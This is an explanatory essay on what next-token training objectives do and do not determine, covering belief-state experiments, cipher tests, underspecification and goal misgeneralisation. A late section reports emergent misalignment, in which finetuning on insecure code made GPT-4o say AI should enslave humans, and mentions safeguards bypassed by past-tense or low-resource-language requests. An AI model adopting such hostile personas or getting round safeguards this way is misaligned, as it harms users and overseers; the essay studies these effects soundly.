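Let b be the reader's probability that the source is in state A. If the next symbol is x, Bayes' rule changes b to

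b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

For y, the 0.8 and the 0.2 are swapped. Accounting for the possible switch then changes b′ to 0.9b′ + 0.1(1 − b′), which is the new b. The correct probability that the next symbol is x is 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b).

| Symbols so far | Belief that the state is A | Probability that x comes next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| x x x y | 0.59 | 0.55 |
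| y x x x | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| y y y y | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The third and fifth rows end in the same symbol, and the third and fourth contain the same symbols in a different order, yet the correct predictions differ within each pair. A model that uses only the last symbol, or only the symbol counts, therefore can't reach the lowest loss. The belief b summarises everything in the past that matters for prediction. It is the state of a dynamical system that takes each symbol as input and updates by Bayes' rule.

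In this example the belief and the next-symbol probability contain the same information, but a belief can contain more. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 1 can be sure that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 1 0, because that 0 could be either the random bit or the fixed 0. If a 0 follows in both cases, the symbol after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two cases as the same because their next-symbol probabilities matched would get at least one of these symbols wrong.

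A recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if its hidden state keeps every distinction that matters for later predictions. This is a theorem for recurrent networks, but a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues treat the same claim about its residual stream as a hypothesis.

### Belief states in trained transformers

To test it, they trained a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 64 numbers on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Because they knew the process, they could calculate the correct belief after any sequence. A belief gives each hidden state a probability, and since the three probabilities add up to 1, it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs in Mess3 form a fractal there. A linear map from the residual stream to the triangle reproduced the fractal, even for sequences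 they hadn't used to fit it. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence and refitted the map, it sent everything to the centre.

A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. It is more informative because many of its 36 belief states give identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction. However, Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the vectors from all layers.

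A good linear fit is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the fit can be good before training. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies beliefs about interacting agents, R² was at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. The fit should therefore be compared with the untrained network's. Training did make a difference in Shai and colleagues' experiment, where the fractal emerged gradually. The objective also doesn't determine how a network represents beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

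These networks were trained only on the artificial process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead studies six ordinary open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden-state processes, most of them newly invented. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear map recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the process and the model.

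Balcells and colleagues also replaced the vectors at the last ten letters with ones that encoded a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's prediction moved to what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce the target prediction. This is causal evidence, which the 2024 experiments lacked. It doesn't settle whether the models use the whole belief, because each belief also contains the next-token probabilities, which could account for the effect. The 40 processes were also chosen partly because language models can predict them well.

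Real text has far more hidden variables than these processes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added one to ordinary-looking prose by steering the model that wrote it in one of eight directions at each token. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text, and a linear map from its residual stream recovered the ideal belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. The R² was 0.41 for a comparison model trained on text where the direction jumped at random. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only a little from learning how they follow one another.

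The number of combined states is another obstacle. Ten independent variables with eight values each have about a billion joint states, far more than the residual stream has dimensions, but a separate belief about each variable takes only 80 numbers in total. According to Jerpelea, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that small transformers keep separate beliefs in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream.

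### Ciphers and counting

The clearest success in predicting behaviour comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned from the objective and the training text to three predictions, which should hold even for tasks with exactly one right answer:

- **Task:** Accuracy should be higher on tasks that are common in internet text, because the model has seen more examples of them.
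- **Output:** Accuracy should be higher when the right answer is a probable piece of text.
- **Input:** Accuracy should sometimes be higher when the input is probable, but this effect should be weaker.

The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). If a model had learned a cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every answer but one, and the second would not matter. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the second factor can change which is most probable. Suppose a coded sentence decodes to "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and the model's knowledge of the cipher favours "code" over "come" by 9 to 1. If "come" is 50 times as probable in that sentence, the model will favour "come", which is wrong. It would favour "code" if its knowledge of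 the cipher favoured that word by 1,000 to 1.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in internet text, but a shift of 2 is no harder to decode. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three common shifts and below 3% on each of the other 22. Its accuracy did not follow frequency exactly, since 13 is by far the most common shift in the text they counted but GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3.

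When GPT-4 decoded a cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51% for probable sentences to 13% for scrambled ones. On a rare shift, it sometimes wrongly produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy, as we would expect if it got almost no information from the cipher and relied on the probability of the output. For encoding, where the probability of the input varied, accuracy fell only from 21% to 11%, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect.

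In the counting test, the models had to count the letters or words in lists of up to 100 items. GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in internet text (rank correlation 0.88) than with the number's size (0.76), even though longer lists are harder to count. McCoy and colleagues found much higher accuracy on common numbers such as 30 than on their rarer neighbours.

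If GPT-4 does better on some tasks because they are more common in text, the gap should disappear when two tasks are equally common. Its sorting scores matched this prediction. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in the text as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on the first and 32% on the second. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and it scored 82% and 80%.

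The first prediction is the least distinctive, because almost any system that learns from examples does better with more of them. Errors that favour probable text are more specific to models that predict text. The predictions depend on the formula for the loss, the statistics of the training text, and the assumption that the model has learned the task imperfectly.

### The same tests on reasoning models

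These scores are now out of date, but some of the patterns lasted. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On the cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished, but it returned in harder versions of two tasks. On some rare tasks, the model was as accurate as on the common versions but used many more tokens. For example, it scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, but with far more reasoning than when it used the first letters.

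Other teams found similar effects with related tests. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o 25 English texts and 25 strings of nonsense words. When the shift was 3, it decoded all of the English and 28% of the nonsense. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that chat models tended to give fluent but wrong decryptions, while reasoning models followed the cipher's pattern more closely but made errors applying it.

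By early 2025, rare shifts had almost no effect on accuracy in the best case. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested single seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4% of them, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o. o3-mini made 10 errors in 625 words, so its accuracy on the 22 rare shifts was at least 98%. All the words were highly probable, so the test can't show whether improbable outputs were still harder. McCoy and colleagues had predicted only that some cases are harder than others, and when a model gets everything right, that prediction can be tested only by comparing the length of its reasoning across cases.

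### Language models as simulators

The hidden variable behind a text can also be the kind of person who wrote it. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus on the website of the AI safety company Conjecture, bases a general interpretation of language models on this idea. It describes the model as a simulator and the characters and processes in its text as simulacra, which may or may not have goals. The blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with three older pictures of AI: an agent that pursues a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. In dynamical systems terms, the simulator corresponds to the update rule, and a simulacrum to a pattern in one trajectory.

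Suppose that half the people who take a certain kind of quiz answer each question correctly 95% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. An ideal predictor of their answers assigns probability 0.675 to a correct first answer. If the text already contains two right answers, the probability that the next one is correct rises to 0.87. If it contains two wrong ones, the probability falls to 0.40, because the writer is almost certainly in the less accurate group. The same weights should therefore show different levels of knowledge after different prompts, and a wrong answer in one context does not prove that the model lacks the ability. For the same reason, we can't infer one fixed goal for the model from the goals of a character it writes.

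Other parts of this reading are vague. "Simulating" could mean simulating the world, the author or only the text, and the objective doesn't settle which, because it depends only on output probabilities. Prediction can also be harder than what the author did. Someone can choose two large primes, multiply them and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, which the author never did. The reading also doesn't specify which character a given prompt will produce. Without a list of possible authors and their probabilities, almost any output fits some character, so the reading is hard to refute. The hidden-state experiments avoid this problem because the researchers calculate the correct belief in advance. The essay itself applies the description only to the extent that the network does what its objective rewards.

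### What these predictions assume

Every argument from the objective to a network's behaviour needs three conditions:

1. **The loss is close to its minimum.** The fit to the Chinchilla data gives a model with ten billion parameters a loss of 1.98, against a floor of 1.82. If the floor is the true entropy, the divergence is 0.16 nats per token, or about 160 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens. McCoy and colleagues' predictions concern this remaining error, so they need a further assumption about where it falls.
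2. **The inputs are familiar.** The objective constrains a model only in contexts that the training text contains, and only weakly in rare ones. Anything beyond that depends on how the network generalises, and networks with equally low loss can generalise differently.
3. **The objective stays the same.** Reinforcement learning after pretraining breaks this condition, though its effect can be quite local. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models before and after this stage and found that their next-token probabilities differed mainly at the first two positions of a response. In Olmo-3-7B, the probability of one opening cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the two versions largely agreed from then on, but supplying such a cue by hand was enough to bring the original model's accuracy close to that of the retrained one.

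## What the training objective leaves undetermined

Two networks can have the same loss and still respond differently to an input that neither met in training. To predict how a network will treat such an input, we need to know something besides its training objective. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The objective scores a network's outputs on the training inputs and nothing else.
2. Many different networks get equally good scores.
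3. Some of these networks give different outputs on other inputs.
4. So something besides the objective determines which behaviour we get.

Researchers call the situation in steps 2 and 3 underspecification.

### Two cues that always coincide

Suppose a network has to recognise yellow lines. It gives each object the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for yellow objects and 0 for others, and x₂ is 1 for lines and 0 for others. The score should be 1 for yellow lines and 0 for everything else. If every yellow object in the training data is a line and every line is yellow, the loss is ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)² on each yellow line and 0 on every other object. The training loss is therefore zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, whether the network relies on colour, shape or both.

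Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. Where training ends then depends on details that the loss doesn't mention:

| Training set-up | Final colour weight | Final shape weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The colour weight starts at 0.6, the shape weight at 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both start at 0, with steps four times as large for the colour weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
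| Each weight is the square of a trainable number, and they start at 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

All four networks have zero loss, but given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the first scores them equally and the other three score the gem higher.

Step 1 holds for a pure prediction loss, but many developers add a penalty on large weights. In the example, adding a small penalty on w₁² + w₂² gives the loss a single minimum, with both weights just below 0.5. This removes the ambiguity without using any information about which cue the developer intended.

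Step 2 is trivially true, because reordering the 128 neurons of a layer, along with their connections, gives about 4 × 10²¹⁵ arrangements of the weights that all compute the same function. Only differences in the outputs matter here. Trained next-token predictors can differ in their outputs only within the error that remains after training and in contexts that are rare in the training data or absent from it.

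Step 3 is an empirical claim. Step 4 follows from the others, but the "something" could be either chance or a regular tendency of the training method that we can learn and use for prediction. Most of the disagreement is about which it is.

### Fifty image classifiers

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested step 3 by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet images, on badly corrupted versions of these images, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

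| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

On pixelated images, the networks' accuracy ranged from about 15% to 24% within two standard deviations of the average. A developer could not have used ordinary accuracy to pick the networks that did better on corrupted images, because the correlation between the two accuracies was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

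Networks with similar average accuracy can also give different answers. Accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied between networks, but two networks disagreed on 51% of its images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Some disagreement is expected, because the networks were wrong on about three quarters of the ObjectNet images and each image has many possible wrong answers.

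D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data favour the wrong cue. Their example of such a failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining that classifier would probably reproduce the fault, whereas a fault caused by underspecification appears with some seeds and not others. By this standard, most of the trouble with pixelated images is not due to underspecification, because all 50 networks lost around 56 points and the seed changed the drop by only a few points either way.

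Changing the seed may also reach only a small share of the solutions that fit the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models together and penalised them for sensitivity to the same image features. In one example, three models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures, in both training and validation, but relied on different parts of the pictures. This shows that other solutions exist, but not that ordinary training would find them.

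### When recurrent networks agree

Researchers can compare the mechanisms of recurrent networks as well as their answers. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) provides the broadest evidence that these mechanisms agree. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the three-bit memory. They used four architectures, two nonlinear functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 seeds for each combination.

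For the three-bit memory, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the state near each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went, which gave a map of the connections between fixed points. These maps were very similar across all the architectures, but the geometry of the activity, meaning how the states were arranged in space, differed systematically with the architecture and the nonlinear function. They left out of this comparison any network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. These networks were less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to differ from the rest.

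Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variety. Their simplest network had two neurons and four weights. Its state started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. They trained it from 10,000 sets of random initial weights and found at least three kinds of solution. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, and some had a cycle that passed near it. In others, the state passed through the target at the right time and then decayed to zero.

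They also trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network receives two pulses and has to respond after the second, once the interval between them has passed again. Four types of solution covered 93% of the networks. Some networks followed the same path through state space after both pulses, so if the second pulse came too late, they responded without it. Others entered a cycle after the first pulse and stayed in it until the second arrived. This difference did not show up at the intervals used in training.

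Turner and colleagues suggest that the tasks in the 2019 study allowed less variety because they required an informative output at every moment, while their own tasks required one only at the end. Some later evidence fits this explanation. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, networks had to stay silent for a delay and then respond. When the researchers scored the task for an extra 30 milliseconds after the response, most networks learned cycles instead of stable points.

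But Qian and Pehlevan's 2026 study of memory shows that freedom alone does not produce variety. Their linear network had to be right at only one moment, yet gradient descent from small weights still led to persistent activity. Other solutions appeared when they changed the costs. In nonlinear networks, a strong enough penalty on activity, relative to the penalty on weights, eliminated solutions based on stable fixed points. For the linear network they also proved that

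total activity × sensitivity to noise ≥ (length of the delay)²

so a network already at this limit can halve its activity only by at least doubling its sensitivity.

The most systematic comparison is Huang, Singh and colleagues' *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, stopped each run at about the same loss, and compared the networks' weights, dynamics and behaviour. They measured behaviour by the spread of errors when a trial or its delay was twice as long as in training.

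| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training reshapes the network's internal features more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complicated weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

A harder task rules out more mechanisms, which explains the first row. The networks in the second row worked more alike on familiar trials but diverged more on unfamiliar ones, so it is risky to judge networks by their internal similarity. Huang and colleagues suspect that overfitting partly explains the greater divergence.

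Networks trained on the same task can also share part of a mechanism and differ in the rest. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. All 20 used a separate group of neurons for the slowest rhythm, but the way the other three rhythms shared neurons varied from run to run.

### What selects one solution

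Initial weights matter most when the solutions lie far apart. In the two-neuron task, some solutions formed isolated regions in weight space, and Turner and colleagues could attribute the kind of solution a network reached to its initial weights. Initial weights hardly matter when training leads to the same solution from everywhere. In Qian and Pehlevan's task of adding up one of two noisy signals, for example, ten seeds at each of four initialization scales all led to the usual pair of line attractors.

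The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect which solution a network reaches. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares three optimisers on small networks with identical starting weights. Plain gradient descent treats all weights alike, AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately, and Shampoo also takes into account how changes to different weights interact. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled one way, then a second, then a third. The Shampoo networks forgot less of the earlier versions, and their internal activity occupied fewer directions. Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately, so a badly chosen step size is unlikely to explain the differences, but they present the experiment as an illustration rather than a general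 result.

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, the step size used in training clearly affected how networks learned to produce a delayed response. Networks trained with large steps tended to form a cycle, while those trained with small steps could form a region of slow points. Both responded correctly during the trial, but afterwards the cycle produced the response repeatedly, while the slow points led to a steady state. One network had slow points early in training and a cycle later, so the mechanism can also depend on when training stops.

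The effect of data order is harder to isolate, because a single seed often sets both the order and the starting weights. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) used a separate seed for each and finetuned the language model BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks. Order and starting weights contributed about equally to the variation in test scores. An extreme order has a much larger effect. When Pascanu and colleagues trained networks on one pair of digits at a time, every network got worse at the earlier pairs, and the decline was much sharper with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, than with Shampoo.

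Architecture changes how likely each solution is. Turner and colleagues trained networks to reproduce an interval and found one type of solution that never occurred in 400 basic recurrent networks but was the most common type in GRUs, which have gates. Other types occurred in every architecture. Architecture can matter even between networks that can represent exactly the same functions. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) cites work on one such pair, a convolutional and a fully connected linear network, which training leads towards different functions.

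### Agents that go to the wrong object

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, to collect reward. If two goals always coincide in training, the agent can earn full reward by pursuing either. In goal misgeneralisation, the two goals later separate and the agent competently pursues one that its designer did not intend.

Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agents generally went to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this with more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes of 5 × 5 cells. They trained 100 agents with different seeds and tested each in the same 1,000 new mazes.

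They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. Agents sometimes stepped on the second object by accident, so a rate of about 80% already meant a full preference. To check competence, they measured the length of each run. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and random movement took about 96.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line. Neither a preference for yellow nor a preference for lines can explain both results. The explanation is probably the image format, which stores separate values for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a green line or a yellow gem, but it can't pick out a red line.

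To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and trained 100 new agents. The agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green line, though many had no strong preference. Their choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, and the rest is unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

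Another 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. If such agents occur once in 512 runs, a researcher who trained 100 would have an 82% chance of seeing none.

The mazes are simple, and the seed changed both the training mazes and the starting weights, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that reward in training was compatible with several targets, and that an observer can easily misdescribe the target. "Yellow" and "line" were both natural guesses, but most of the agents seem to have learned neither.

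### Narrow finetuning with broad effects

Finetuning raises the same problem for language models, because a small set of new examples can fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Yet on a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the finetuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

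The same flawed code did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The effect therefore depended on the code being harmful to someone who had asked for ordinary help. Those examples fit both "write flawed code" and "act against the user".

Later studies suggest why training produced the broad rule. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction in the model's internal vectors that was also active in text by morally questionable characters. Adding this direction produced harmful answers, and subtracting it reduced them. On this account, finetuning strengthened a character that the model had already learned in pretraining. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained models on bad advice in a single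 subject. When they added a penalty for changing the model's behavior on other subjects, the models learned to give bad advice only in that subject. Without the penalty, the models learned the broad rule, which reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a weight change of the same size.

The two explanations are compatible. If the model already contains a hostile character, strengthening it takes a smaller change than building a new rule limited to code or medicine. But researchers worked out this explanation after seeing the effect, which varied a good deal in size between models.

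### How a model leaves the inputs it was trained on

A pretraining objective constrains a language model on text that people wrote. Two things then take the model away from such text.

Later training stages change the weights but score the model on a much narrower set of inputs. All inputs share the same weights, so behaviour also changes on inputs the new stage never scores. The first objective no longer applies, so nothing corrects those changes. This also weakens safety training. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which developers' safeguards failed after further finetuning on harmless data, or when users put a request in the past tense or in a language with little training text.

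The model's own output is the other cause, because any mistake in it stays in the context. Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the text unlike anything in the training data, and the text never recovers. After 1,000 tokens, 37% of texts would still resemble the training data, and after 10,000 tokens only about 1 in 22,000 would. Real texts often recover, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but repetition loops show that a model can also get stuck in text it has generated. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this problem because it scores the model's own text, but it uses a different objective and covers only the tasks the developer chose.

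### Can the choice be narrowed?

More varied data can reduce this ambiguity. In the example with two weights, adding a single yellow gem labelled "not the target" forces the colour weight to 0 and the shape weight to 1, whatever the starting point or optimiser. Internet text contains a huge number of such contrasts, which is a good reason to expect less ambiguity in language models than in maze agents.

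The reply works only for contrasts that the data contain. If the cues still coincide, more data of the same kind will not help. Teney and colleagues argue that a model needs examples from several different environments, or pairs of examples that differ in one relevant respect, and that scaling up data sets and networks does not automatically provide these. The number of contrasts needed can also grow quickly with the number of cues. With 20 cues, a simple weighted sum needs only 19 well-chosen contrasts, but a network that can treat every combination differently needs about a million.

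D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model, pretrained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. Average accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and the spread between seeds fell from 2.4 points to 0.8. On images with changed contrast, accuracy rose from 9.1% to 46.2%, but the spread grew from 0.8 points to 1.9. Scale therefore made the model far more accurate on unfamiliar images without consistently making it more predictable.

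Another reply is that large networks converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, even between image and text models, because they all describe the same world. Results for recurrent networks support a version of this. Huang and colleagues found that wider networks were more alike in weights, dynamics and behaviour, with sizes ranging from 32 to 512 neurons on one of the tasks. But they had to hold fixed how much training reshaped the networks' features, because in standard set-ups training reshapes a wider network's features less, which can make the dynamics differ more.

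Convergence with size may also depend on the optimiser. Pascanu and colleagues point out that a larger network has more minima close to its starting weights, which helps gradient descent end at one with small weights. An algorithm that made large jumps would lose that tendency.

I expect convergence to help more with questions about what a model represents than with questions about what it does with that information. Two agents could represent colour and shape identically and still go to different objects. If all large models did converge on the same behaviour, that behaviour would be easier to forecast from earlier models, but it could still be behaviour that nobody intended.

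The strongest reply adds the known tendencies of training to the prediction. In simple cases, the objective and the training method together determine the result exactly, even though the objective alone does not. When a straight boundary can separate the data, many boundaries classify every example correctly, but *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* cites a proof that gradient descent on logistic regression approaches the one with the widest margin. The weights in the colour and shape example are just as predictable once we know the starting values and the step sizes.

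For larger networks, the known tendencies are mostly qualitative. Researchers can say that gradient descent from small weights favours persistent memories, or that large steps favour cycles in one kind of task. They could not have predicted that maze agents would divide according to colour channels, or that training on flawed code would make a model hostile. Even after Ramanauskas and Şimşek had identified the channels, they could expect only a roughly even split between red and green. They had to train each agent and put it in a maze with both to find out which one it would follow.
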